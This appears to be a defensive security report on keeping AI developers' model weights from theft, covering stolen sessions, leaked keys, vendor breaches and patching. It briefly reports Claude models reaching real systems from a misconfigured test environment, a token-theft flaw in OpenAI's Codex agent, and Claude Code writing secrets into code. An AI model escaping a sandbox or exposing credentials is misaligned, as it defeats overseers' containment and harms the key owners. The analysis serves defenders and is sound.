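A shorter session leaves a thief less time to use a stolen token. Suppose a session lasts for a time *L* and the malware copies the token at a random moment during it. The time remaining is then equally likely to be anything between zero and *L*, with an average of *L*/2. If a buyer tries the token after a delay *d*, the chance that it still works is 1 − *d*/*L*, or zero once *d* exceeds *L*.

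| Session length | Average time left at theft | Still valid after 10 minutes | After 6 hours | After 1 day | After 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | over 99% | 99% | 97% | 77% |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 99% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 83% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For a session of length *L* and a delay of *d*, a buyer gets an average of (*L* − *d*)²/(2*L*) of use from each stolen token, counting expired tokens as zero. With a 30-day session and a week's delay, that is still almost nine days.

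The benefit therefore depends on how quickly logs reach a buyer, and Okta's batch is only indirect evidence of that. If every Anthropic token in it had lasted 30 days, and all the logs were equally old, 29% unexpired would imply a delay of about three weeks. Okta does not give the tokens' real lifetimes, so this is only a rough illustration. Sellers probably also give away older logs and charge for fresh ones. Even so, if a log takes a day or more to sell, a stolen session will have expired whether it lasted 12 hours or one. Cutting sessions from 30 days to 12 hours therefore gives most of the protection against this market.

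Shortening the session limit from 12 hours to one hour matters against attackers who act quickly. The criminal who runs the malware can use a stolen token within seconds, either manually or automatically. Under a one-hour limit, the token still works for another half hour on average, which is long enough to create a new access token or register a login device. Anthropic's hourly login for privileged cloud accounts is therefore most useful when those accounts can't create lasting access without another check.

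A short limit can also fail because of how the service applies it. Some services restart the clock whenever someone uses the session, so a thief can keep it alive by staying active. Others issue short-lived tokens and renew them with a longer-lived "refresh token". Okta found that most tokens of one common type in the batch lasted between a few minutes and an hour, but infostealers can copy the refresh tokens too. The central single sign-on service causes the same problem if its session lasts for weeks, since its cookie can open new sessions in every connected application. The limit needs to apply to the longest-lived token on the computer, and renewal should require touching the hardware key again.

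Even this achieves less than the table suggests if the malware stays on the computer, because the malware can copy a new token after every login, including when an engineer logs in every hour.

### Refusing requests from other networks

A company can also configure a service to accept requests only from a list of network addresses, such as those of its offices and the gateway that remote staff connect through. The service then rejects a stolen token used from any other address, even if the token is still valid. Thieves usually route their traffic through an address in the victim's city, which can fool software that looks for suspicious travel but doesn't get them past the company's list.

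Allowing logins only from approved network addresses costs little where staff already work through one gateway, and it would have blocked the outside connections in the Snowflake thefts. It works less well when the list of addresses is too broad. If a company approves all of a cloud provider's addresses so that its own programs can connect, an intruder can rent a server from the same provider. The gateway also has its own login, and if that session is easy to steal, a thief can use it to reach the approved network. Some outside services don't offer address rules, or offer them only for certain kinds of access.

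### Tying the session to one computer

With Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), a copied cookie soon stops working. After login, the browser has the computer's security chip create a public and a private key. The server receives the public key and issues a short-lived cookie. To renew the cookie, the browser must prove that it still has access to the private key. That key cannot leave the chip (Help Net Security, *To counter cookie theft, Chrome ships device-bound session credentials*, 2026), so a thief can use a copied cookie until it expires but cannot renew it from another computer.

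In the calculation above, DBSC cuts *L* to the life of a single cookie without making the engineer log in again. If a cookie lasted ten minutes, a thief could use it for five minutes on average.

Google tried a weaker fix in 2024, when Chrome began encrypting sensitive browser data so that other programs could not easily read it. Infostealer developers quickly found ways around it, according to Okta. DBSC is harder to defeat in the same way because there is no readable copy of the private key to steal.

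Adoption has been quick in Chrome and slow elsewhere. W3C published *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025) as a first public draft in August 2025. Google made DBSC publicly available in Chrome for Windows in April 2026. The following month, it turned DBSC on by default for users of Workspace, its office software suite, as *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced. Chrome on Mac has since begun to support it.

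Sources disagree about whether Microsoft's Edge browser supports DBSC. *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained* (Delitz, 2025, updated October 2026) lists support in version 147, while *Introducing dbsc.dev* (Helme) describes Chrome as the only browser with DBSC. Apple has announced nothing for Safari, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has taken a negative position on the proposal.

Each website also has to add DBSC to its own login system, so browser support alone is not enough. An AI developer can require Chrome and add DBSC to its internal tools, but it has to wait for vendors to add it to the services it buys. DBSC covers only browser sessions, so command-line programs need a different protection. There is still little evidence of how well DBSC works. CyberInsider's *Chrome rolls out hardware-bound session protection to combat infostealer malware* reports that Google has seen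 a measurable fall in successful hijackings on services that use it, but this is Google's own account of early use of a system it designed.

### Searching the criminal markets

Because sellers advertise logs and even give some away, a company can search them for its name. Several security firms collect logs and alert customers when an employee's address or a company login page appears in them. The company can then cancel the employee's sessions, change the employee's passwords and find the infected computer. In principle, this would have worked well for Snowflake's customers, because credentials for about 80% of the accounts had leaked before the attack, and some of the passwords had been circulating for years.

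Market searches work less well for session tokens than for passwords. A password stays useful until someone changes it, which gives the company months to find it, but an intruder may use a token on the day it is stolen. Monitoring firms also see only the logs they can buy or that sellers give away, so they miss any that a thief keeps or sells privately to one customer. A contractor's log may also be hard to recognise if he uses a personal email address. Market searches are therefore best for cleaning up after old infections, including those on home computers that the company can't inspect.

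### Malware that works from the victim's computer

Most of these defences are meant to make a token useless once it leaves the engineer's computer. An intruder can avoid them by using the session on that computer instead of copying the cookie. His malware can operate her browser or pass his own traffic through her laptop, so the requests come from an approved device on an approved network. With DBSC, the security chip renews the session as usual, because the activity looks to the server like the engineer's. If her session ends, the malware waits until she logs in again.

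Birgisson and Monsen of Google presented Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) as a defense against malware that moves login sessions elsewhere, but they accepted that a browser can't defend itself against malware running with the same privileges.

Forcing the intruder to stay on the laptop still helps, because he can no longer buy a text file and use it months later. He needs live control of one particular computer while it is switched on, and the company's monitoring software has a chance to detect his activity. A commodity attacker with thousands of other victims to choose from will probably move on, but a mid-tier attacker who wants one developer's weights may well accept the extra trouble.

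Against him, the company has to rely on keeping malware off the laptop and limiting what one logged-in person can do. A separate computer for work on the weights helps keep malware out. If it runs only approved programs and can't open email or the public web, the engineer has far fewer ways to infect it by accident. An infostealer on her everyday laptop would find no session for the weight store, because she never logs in to the store from that laptop.

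## Keys and tokens that software uses

Programs also log in to the weight store, often with no engineer present. An inference server has to load the weights whenever it restarts, and a backup job may run overnight. These programs use machine credentials, which engineers usually call secrets. SE Radio's *Dwayne McDaniel on the Engineering Challenges of Secrets Management* (2026) applies the term to any plain text that grants access when used.

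| Credential | What a program does with it | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| API key | Calls an online service | Run up the owner's bill or read the owner's data |
| Cloud service account key | Acts inside the company's cloud | Read any storage the account can read, perhaps including weights |
| Repository token | Reads or changes stored code | Copy private code or add malicious code |
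| Code-signing key | Marks an app as the company's own | Make malware look like the company's app |

An OAuth grant, which lets one company's application act inside another's systems, also works through tokens of this kind.

A second factor can't protect these credentials because no person is there to supply it. If a company stored the second factor on the same server as the key, a thief would copy both.

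Machine credentials outnumber staff logins because a program may need a separate credential for each service it uses, and another set for its test version. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), a survey of more than 2,900 security managers, puts the ratio at 109 machine identities for every human one. That figure is probably rough. Palo Alto sells identity security, and the companies surveyed also expect their human identities to grow by 56%, according to Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1*, which is far faster than most companies hire.

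### Where the keys leak

The quickest way to give a program its key is to paste the key into the code. If the code goes onto GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, anyone may be able to read the key. Deleting it later doesn't help much, because GitHub keeps earlier versions of each file. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, 34% more than the year before. GitGuardian sells tools that find leaked secrets, so it benefits from a high count, though it does filter out strings that only look like keys.

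GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories (a repository is a project's store of code), compared with 5.6% of public ones. The difference may arise partly because company projects are larger, but programmers also take less care when they think outsiders can't see their work. An intruder who has reached the third step of the intrusion described earlier can read the code in internal repositories.

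Keys leak in several other places:

- *Notebooks.* Researchers use these documents to mix code with its results. A key can sit in the code or appear in the printed output.
- *Build logs.* The software that assembles a program records what it does, and the record may include a key. GitGuardian's *Initial Access Changed. The Attack Path Did Not* points out that one such token may open the system that releases new software, where an intruder can find more.
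- *Container images.* These package a program with everything it needs to run. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) reports 393 different leaked tokens in images on Replicate, a service that runs AI models. One belonged to the Replicate team's own account on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, and had spread to the images of 76 other applications.
- *Chat messages.* Staff paste keys into Slack or a support ticket while fixing something urgent. In 2025, 28% of the incidents GitGuardian recorded inside companies occurred only in such tools, and it rated 57% of those as critical, compared with 44% of those found only in code.

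The same key is often stored in many places. In late 2025, malware called Shai-Hulud 2 searched programmers' computers and build machines for secrets. GitGuardian later analysed what the malware had collected from 6,943 of these machines and found that at least 3,760 of the secrets still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine.

### Coding agents that hold tokens

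A coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes code for a user, can leak a key by writing it into the code. GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of the public code changes that Anthropic's Claude Code helped to write in 2025, about twice the average for all public changes. The gap had closed by December, after the release of a newer model. People also put keys in the files that connect agents to other services, and GitGuardian found 2,117 working keys in public files of this kind.

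The agent also needs its own token to reach the user's repositories. Researchers at BeyondTrust, another security vendor, found a flaw in OpenAI's agent Codex that exposed this token. Someone with access to a shared repository could have obtained the GitHub tokens of others who used Codex on it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026). With a token, the attacker could have reached any code the token's owner had allowed Codex to use, which in some companies is a lot.

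These tokens expired quickly, but an automated attack could have used them in time, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise*. BeyondTrust reported the flaw to OpenAI in late December 2025, and OpenAI fixed it before the details became public in March. OpenAI also reduced what each token could access and how long it lasted. As with stolen sessions, short expiry does little to stop an attacker who can take the token while the agent is working.

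### Leaks at leading AI companies

In 2025 the security company Wiz searched GitHub for secrets belonging to the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies that includes Anthropic. Excluding the few companies with no presence on GitHub, 65% had leaked at least one secret that Wiz could verify, according to its *Exposure Report*.

Wiz, which sells security products, searched much more thoroughly than an ordinary scanner does. It checked old versions, deleted copies and build logs, as well as the personal accounts of people who appeared to work for each company. It found a leak at one company with no public repositories and none at another with 60, so having many public repositories doesn't make leaks inevitable.

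The 65% also includes both trivial and serious keys. The most serious one Wiz described was a Hugging Face token in a deleted copy of some code, which gave access to about 1,000 private models. Anyone who found it could have skipped most of the five steps of an intrusion. Wiz did not name the company or say how valuable the models were. Wiz also found keys to an experiment-tracking service, and these keys exposed the training data of many private models.

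Almost half of Wiz's warnings did not reach the affected company or got no answer. LangChain and ElevenLabs, the two companies it named, fixed their leaks promptly, but Wiz did not say how many others did. The cheapest step an AI developer can take in response is to publish an address for such warnings and have someone read them.

### How long a leaked key works

Attackers can't use a leaked key after its owner cancels it, but most owners don't cancel. Each January GitGuardian retests keys that worked when it first found them in public code. In January 2026, 64% of the keys found in 2022 still worked, as did 77% of those found in 2025. If the two groups are alike, owners who cancel a leaked key mostly do so within the first year, and few of the others do so later. GitGuardian emails people whose secrets it finds, so not knowing about the leak is only part of the explanation.

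*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) searched about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working keys for 14 services, including 181 for OpenAI. The keys had been public for an average of 12 months, but that overstates how long a typical leak lasts because it leaves out keys that owners had already cancelled.

The researchers then warned the owners. Within two weeks, the number of keys visible on the sites fell by 50%, but the number that worked fell by only 26%. Many owners had deleted the key from the page but left it active, so anyone with an old copy of the page could still use it. After almost six months, 56% of the keys still worked.

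GitGuardian noted that Verizon's 2025 report gave a much shorter figure, a median of 94 days to deal with a secret leaked on GitHub. That median covers only 141 cases, and probably only those that somebody fixed.

### Scanning, vaults, rotation and scope

Scanning is the easiest remedy to adopt and the weakest. A scanner on the programmer's computer looks for text that resembles a key and blocks the change before it reaches the shared repository. This works well when a service gives its keys a distinctive format. In the study by Demir and colleagues, 85% of the strings that looked like Telegram keys worked, but only 119 of the 1.9 million strings flagged as GitHub tokens did. If a company blocked every such match, its programmers would soon look for ways to turn the scanner off.

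Code scanners also miss keys that enter a program when build software assembles it for release. Of the leaks in JavaScript, the language that runs in web pages, 62% appeared only in the assembled files. A company therefore has to scan its finished programs and chat tools as well as its code.

A central vault is a better place for programmers to keep keys. When a program needs a key, it requests one from the vault, which checks that the program is allowed to have it and records the request. But the program has to log in to the vault, and if it uses a stored password, the company still has a stored secret to protect. Vaults also put many keys in one place, so one breach can expose many of them. In June 2024, Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored with their applications and told them to replace their credentials. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in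 the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) discusses this case and recommends keeping keys out of the text an AI agent reads and letting a vault supply them when the agent acts.

With a vault, a company can replace its keys automatically on a schedule, which engineers call rotation. As with stolen sessions, a stolen key then works for half its life on average, which is 45 days for a 90-day key, instead of years. Rotation stalls because the same key may be in build systems, container images and a supplier's software, and anything the company forgets to update will stop working. The safe order is to issue the new key, move every program to it, check that nothing still uses the old one, and only then cancel the old key.

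OpenAI had to replace keys quickly in May 2026 after malware on two employees' computers took credentials from internal repositories. Some of those repositories also held the keys that sign OpenAI's apps. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the company replaced every credential in those repositories, temporarily restricted the release of new code and gave Mac users about a month to update before the old apps might stop working. It found no sign that anyone had misused the stolen credentials. In March, a compromised update had run in OpenAI's Mac signing process, an incident covered in Axios' *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026). OpenAI then began to strengthen the protection of such keys but had not finished by the time of the May attack.

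A thief can do less damage with a working key if its permissions are narrow. The 119 GitHub tokens in the website study gave access to 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private, and one token alone opened 3,496. All the tokens allowed changes to the code. If each token had given read-only access to one repository, a thief could have copied at most 119 repositories and altered none.

### Replacing stored keys

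The strongest remedy is to have no stored key. In workload identity federation, a program (the "workload") proves what it is and gets a token that soon expires:

1. An administrator tells the service which identity provider to trust, such as the company's cloud platform, and which program may act as which account.
2. The platform gives the running program a signed statement of its identity.
3. The program sends the statement to the service, which checks the signature and compares the details with the administrator's rule.
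4. The service returns a short-lived token. The program uses it for its requests and repeats the exchange before it expires.

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer this method to customers whose programs call their models, and an AI developer can use it for programs that load weights. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* sets the token's life in seconds at max(60, min(*T*, 2*r*)), where *T* is the administrator's chosen limit and *r* is the time left on the signed statement. If the limit is the default of one hour and the statement has five minutes left, the token lasts ten minutes. By default, Anthropic also refuses a numbered statement that has already been exchanged, so a thief can't get a token with a copy of a used one.

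Careless rules for issuing tokens can remove much of this protection. If a rule accepts any program from a repository, an intruder who can add code there can get a token. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* therefore recommends exact matches over broad patterns. An intruder who takes over the identity provider, or runs his own code inside the approved program, will also receive valid tokens, but only while he stays inside the company's systems.

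### Moving old systems

A company first needs a list of its programs that shows which keys each one uses and who is responsible for it. It then needs an identity provider that can issue signed statements, a separate account for each program, and often small changes to the code. Old keys keep working during the change, so a company can move one program at a time, according to Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026).

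The last step is easy to get wrong because Anthropic's software ignores the new method if it finds an old key in a program's settings. Everything appears to work, but the permanent key stays in use. The company making the switch has to remove the key everywhere, check which credential the program now uses, and delete the key from its account. When Codex finds both, it uses the new method.

Some systems can't make the change. Older databases may accept only a password, and many outside services issue only permanent keys. A company can put a gateway in front of such a system, so that programs prove their identity to the gateway and only the gateway holds the password. Scripts on a programmer's own computer are another exception, and Anthropic's *Authentication* still lists permanent keys as suitable for them. Code-signing keys must last because users' computers have to keep recognising them.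 They are best kept in a hardware device that signs files but never releases the key, though an intruder who controls the signing process could still use the device to sign malware.

Progress across industry is slow, and by one measure it has reversed. In Datadog's *State of Cloud Security*, the share of user accounts on Amazon's cloud with access keys more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. Datadog sells security products too, but the age of a key is easy to measure, and any company can check its own.

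## Breaches through vendors and service providers

An AI developer can protect its own logins and keys well and still lose data from a computer that belongs to someone else. Verizon found a third party involved in almost half of the breaches it studied. A supplier can get round the developer's controls in four ways:

- *Data.* The supplier keeps copies of the developer's data on its own systems, where the developer's login rules don't apply.
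- *Standing access.* An OAuth grant or a support tool lets the supplier act inside the developer's systems at any time.
- *Code.* The developer's programs include packages that outsiders wrote, and these run with the same rights as its own code.
- *People.* The supplier's staff use the developer's systems for their work, and criminals can trick them, bribe them or get hired alongside them.

### Customer data at an analytics company

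Mixpanel sells software that records how people use a website. OpenAI used this software on the site where programmers manage their access to its models. Mixpanel detected an intrusion on 8 November 2025 and traced it to a phishing text message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025). OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) dates the discovery to 9 November. The intruder exported names, email addresses, rough locations and account numbers, but no passwords, API keys or conversations.

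OpenAI could not have seen the theft because it took place on Mixpanel's systems. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating but did not hand over the affected data until 25 November, at least 16 days after it noticed the intruder. OpenAI told the public the next day, stopped using Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its other suppliers. It also warned customers to expect phishing, since the thief now had the email addresses of people who use OpenAI's models.

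The best protection is to send the supplier less data. An analytics service can count visits using a random number for each user, while the developer keeps the list that links numbers to names. Someone who broke into the supplier would then get visit records without names. This doesn't work for a payroll company, which needs to know who it is paying.

### Standing access through a sales chatbot

Salesloft sells software for sales teams, including Drift, a chatbot that companies put on their websites. Drift held OAuth tokens for its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support tickets. According to CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, intruders got into Salesloft's GitHub account as early as March 2025, and later reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. They targeted more than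 700 of Drift's customers.

The thieves used the tokens from 8 to 18 August. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the thieves exported large amounts of data and then searched it for passwords and cloud keys, which could open further systems. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. In its notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the application but did not mention the token theft, as Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out.

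Three of the targets were security companies that have described what happened to them:

| Company | Its Drift token | Result | First warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | In use | Lost the text of its support cases | Salesforce and Salesloft, on 23 August |
| Zscaler | Still active, though Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July | Lost customers' contact details, licence information and some support cases | Salesforce, a week after the thefts ended |
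| Okta | In use | Lost nothing, because Salesforce refused the thieves' network address | Public warnings, which led it to search its logs |

Cloudflare's hardware keys, which had kept phishers out in 2022, made no difference here because the thief logged in as a piece of software. Cloudflare (2025) reconstructed his movements from its logs. He first entered the company's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent part of the next two days learning how the records were organised and how many requests he could make without attracting attention. On 17 August he exported the support cases in just over three minutes and deleted the record of the export job. Cloudflare later found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text, where customers had pasted them while asking for help. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

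Okta had configured Salesforce to accept connections only from listed network addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) calls this the most important control in preventing the breach. Okta sells login security, and three companies are a small sample, but Okta's logs show that the thieves presented a stolen token from an unlisted address and the connection failed. Okta also escaped a similar attack that began in October 2025 with tokens from another supplier, Gainsight, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*.

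A more persistent thief might have got past Okta's address limits. Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that the attempts came in a short burst, and he suspected that a single script had attacked every customer at once. The thieves had already broken into Drift's cloud systems, and requests sent from there might have used an address that Okta allowed. Address limits therefore protect better against commodity attackers than against mid-tier ones.

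Setting them up can also take days or weeks, because the company has to get a list of addresses from each supplier and test that nothing breaks. A developer should therefore start with the services that hold code or credentials, or that provide any route to the weights.

Zscaler's loss points to a cheaper remedy, which is to keep an inventory of every grant. The company stopped using Drift in July but gave itself until the end of August to retire the token, so that it could first check that nothing still depended on it. The thieves used the token in the meantime. Checking first is sensible, but a month is too long. A company can often check the service's logs to see what is using a token, or suspend the token for a day and see whether anyone reports a problem. The inventory should list an owner and an end date for each grant, so that someone is responsible for cancelling it on time.

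Narrower permissions would have reduced the damage at Cloudflare. The company used Drift to let visitors to its website start a conversation, but Drift's credential could also export all of its support cases. A chatbot probably needs to create new records and has little reason to read all the old ones. But some services offer only broad permissions, so a company must either accept the risk or do without the connection.

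Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for Salesforce-connected services every week. Salesloft confirmed that intruders were in its development platform from March to June, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. If the intruders copied the tokens by the end of June, at least 39 days passed before the first known use, and weekly replacement would have made the copies useless by then. Replacement would not have helped if the intruders could still reach the place where Drift stored new tokens. When Zscaler and Okta spoke to CyberScoop, Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got the tokens out.

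Okta also recommends Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which resembles the browser protection DBSC. The program that uses a token must prove that it holds a matching private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. But if the supplier keeps the private key in a file on the same server as the token, a thief can copy both. DPoP protects best when the key is stored in hardware that prevents copying. The service that accepts the token must also support DPoP.

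### Packages that run inside the company

Most modern programs rely on free packages from public collections such as npm, which serves JavaScript programmers. Two attacks on such packages in 2026 led OpenAI to replace its app-signing keys.

The first came on 31 March, when OpenAI's system for signing Mac apps downloaded a malicious version of Axios, a software package. In *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), OpenAI blames two errors in the system's settings. The system identified a component by a floating tag, which the component's maker can move to new code, instead of by the fingerprint of one exact version. It also had no minimum age for new packages. OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not stolen the signing certificate because of the order in which the system ran its steps, but replaced the certificate anyway.

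OpenAI then began setting a minimum age for packages across the company. On 11 May, before it had finished, attackers published malicious versions of TanStack, another popular set of packages. Two employees' computers did not yet have the new settings, which OpenAI said would have prevented them from downloading the malware. OpenAI did not say how it noticed the theft of credentials that followed, or how long the malware had been running.

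With a minimum age of seven days, for example, the package installer refuses any version published within the past week. Security firms scan new releases of popular packages, and other users may notice problems, so a malicious version is often removed before the week ends. The delay doesn't stop malware that stays hidden for longer. It also delays security fixes, so the company needs a quick way to approve urgent ones.

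Pinning fixes the exact version of each package, so a program doesn't pick up new code unless someone decides to install it. It has to cover the packages that each package depends on, since an attacker can use any of them. A programmer who updates to a malicious version will still pin the malware. OpenAI was also adding software that checks where packages come from. The malicious TanStack versions came from the project's own release system, so a check of their origin alone would have accepted them.

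There is no trial comparing companies with and without these settings, but they work because a package can't run on a machine it never reaches. They matter most on machines that load model weights, where a malicious package would have the same access to the weights as the program using it. Those machines can install approved versions from an internal store and have no connection to the public collections.

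### Contractors and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because of its hacking abilities, The Next Web reported. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders was using it. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's summary (2026). The group combined his credentials with details from a breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to train AI. These details concerned Anthropic's past practices and helped the group guess where the model was, according to Fortune (2026). Tom's Hardware adds that this member allegedly used ordinary internet search tools of the kind security researchers use.

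Anthropic described an incident involving the same model in its Risk Report of August 2026. Two summaries of that document, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), allow a comparison with the press accounts:

| | Press accounts, April 2026 | Risk Report, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People | A small online group, including one contractor | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
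| Way in | The contractor's credentials, plus a guess based on the Mercor breach | A flaw in a data-collection platform, which gave them an API key |
| Place | A vendor's environment | A vendor's environment |
| Duration | From the model's release until at least the first reports | Several weeks, about two of them with Mythos Preview |
| How Anthropic found out | Unclear | A tip from outside, in April |
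| Reach | No sign of effects on Anthropic's own systems | No weights taken, no customer data reached |

None of these accounts says the two are the same incident, but they very probably are. The month, the model and the vendor environment all match, and two weeks after 7 April is about when the press reports appeared. If they were separate, outsiders would have reached the same restricted model through vendors twice in a few weeks, and Anthropic would have described one case in detail while omitting the one it had publicly said it was investigating.

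The two accounts of how the group got in could both be true. The group may have used the contractor's login to enter the data-collection platform, obtained a key through a flaw in that platform, and worked out where to use the key from the Mercor details. This sequence is a guess. The Mercor connection is less certain than the rest because it comes from Bloomberg's reporting and neither summary of the Risk Report mentions it.

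The group got access to a model that Anthropic had decided not to release, without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. Nobody took the model's weights, which stay on the developer's servers when someone uses a model through an API key. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that weapons work was unlikely and worries more that someone could have used the answers to train a rival model.

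Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outsider, after the model had been exposed for about two weeks. Mythos Preview became reachable through a security hole that existed before the model did. It would be safer if contractors couldn't reach a new model until someone deliberately gave them access to it.

A second failure on the same platforms lasted much longer, from May 2025 to April 2026. In that time, about 50,000 contract workers exchanged roughly 133 million messages with Anthropic's models while the biological filters were off, according to The Next Web. Someone had applied a setting meant for internal use, which also switched off the record of what the filters would have caught. The vendors vetted the workers themselves, and Anthropic acknowledged that someone seeking biological weapons could probably have got a job with one. In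 a later review, the company found no clearly concerning misuse. It admitted that its previous Risk Report, in February, had not considered these platforms as a source of risk.

Both failures are reasons to give contractors a separate environment. In it, each worker has an individual account that opens only the models needed for the assigned task, the public safeguards stay on, and the developer reviews the logs. Any key should work only inside that environment. Some contractors have to test models without safeguards, so the developer needs exceptions for a small group that it has vetted itself.

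In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models reached real computer systems from a partner's test environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic has since set terms for outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks these partners to block internet access by default, keep API keys outside the test environment, check the configuration before every evaluation and monitor each run live. The partners carry out these checks themselves, so the protection depends on how carefully they do them.

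### Questionnaires, certificates and contracts

Before hiring a supplier, many companies send it a security questionnaire or ask for a certificate. There is very little public evidence on whether either predicts breaches. A proper test would compare later breaches at suppliers that did well on these checks with those at suppliers that did badly, but no such study seems to be public.

The available evidence on security questionnaires is an anecdote. Zscaler's security chief, Sam Curry, told CyberScoop that Salesloft had passed his company's questionnaire and probably hundreds or thousands of others. Salesloft's breach doesn't prove that questionnaires are useless, since careful suppliers suffer breaches too. But if almost every supplier passes, passing doesn't show which ones are careful. Suppliers also write the answers themselves, and they want the sale. Those answers can go out of date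 soon after the contract is signed.

Questions are more useful when the buyer can test the answers. The buyer can try to connect from an unlisted address, ask for a grant that covers only one type of record, or cancel a token and see whether it stops working. Okta urges buyers to make support for such controls a condition of purchase. Okta helped develop the standard it recommends, but a buyer can run these tests whatever standard the supplier follows.

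Contracts mainly help customers respond to a breach faster. They can require the supplier to report a suspected breach within a day, hand over its logs and delete the customer's data when the work ends. Salesloft cancelled the Drift tokens on 20 August, but Cloudflare heard about the thefts only on 23 August. Earlier notice would have let Cloudflare replace the 104 exposed tokens sooner, but the thief had already taken the support cases on 17 August. Financial penalties may make a supplier more careful, but a small company could not pay for the loss of a model that cost $200 million to train.

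### Cloud and data-centre providers

OpenAI dropped Mixpanel within weeks, and Cloudflare removed all of Salesloft's software two days after learning of the thefts. An AI developer can't drop the company that runs its models that quickly. Leaving a large cloud provider would cut off many of the developer's users, and replacing the computing power could take months. Any copies of the weights would also stay on the provider's machines until the provider deleted them.

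Such a provider combines all four kinds of exposure. It stores the weights, has standing control over the machines, supplies the software underneath the developer's programs and employs the people who maintain the buildings. The remedies that protect against breaches through other suppliers are weaker here. Limiting which network addresses can connect offers little protection when the provider runs the network, and requiring two of the developer's employees to approve an action doesn't restrict the provider's administrators. Encryption protects a stored file, but an ordinary server has to decrypt the weights before it can use them.

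The largest cloud companies probably have better security than most AI developers and have protected other firms' secrets for years, but newer providers have a shorter track record. Anthropic's Risk Report warns that the company's exposure grows as it adds computing power from providers whose security varies in maturity, according to ai.rud.is. A thief needs only one copy, so a developer that keeps copies of a model with five providers is roughly as secure as the weakest of them.

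A developer can still keep its best models off providers whose security falls short. It should agree on inspections, staff screening and breach notices before it signs, because it will have little bargaining power once its service depends on the provider. Anthropic restricts where its cloud storage can be and refuses privileged operations from unapproved locations, two of the ten protections for model weights that it lists in the Risk Report. It redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which, so outsiders can't tell how well the protections work on a provider's machines.

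## Software flaws and criminals who use AI to find them

Login pages, vaults and gateways are software, and an intruder who finds a flaw in one may get past it without stealing a password or key. Just under a third of the intrusions in both Verizon's and Mandiant's data began this way. The usual defence is patching, which means installing a corrected version of the program.

### The race to patch

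Once someone discovers a flaw in a program, the program's maker has to write and publish a fix. Each company that uses the program then has to find its affected machines, test the new version and install it. Some attackers may be using the flaw before the fix is published, which makes it a zero-day. Others learn about it by comparing the fixed version with the old one.

Google measures attackers' speed as the average time from the release of a fix to the first known attack. That average was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and about −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In 2025, then, attacks began on average about a week before a fix was released. The average covers only flaws that somebody exploited, and a few that attackers used secretly for months could make it much lower.

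Companies are much slower. Verizon found that the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before, CyberScoop reported. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists flaws that attackers are known to use, and the 13,000 organisations in Verizon's data fully fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38%. Even in strong programmes, 60% to 70% of cases were still open after a week, according to CISO Platform. These figures come from Qualys, which sells software for managing flaws, but they draw on more than a billion records, according to *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026).

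Adding the two averages gives a rough estimate of about 50 days of exposure for an exploited flaw, 7 before the fix exists and 43 after. It is rough because one average is a mean, the other is a median, and they cover different sets of flaws. A company that installed every fix within a day would cut the total to 8. The days after the fix also matter because more attackers join in. At least two groups exploited a 2025 flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, before the fix came out, and three more did so afterwards.

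The median organisation had 16 flaws from CISA's list to fix in 2025, up from 11. The share fixed fell from 38% to 26%, but multiplying it by the number of flaws gives about four fixed in each year. Companies seem to have done the same amount of patching, so the lower share may reflect more flaws to fix rather than slower patching.

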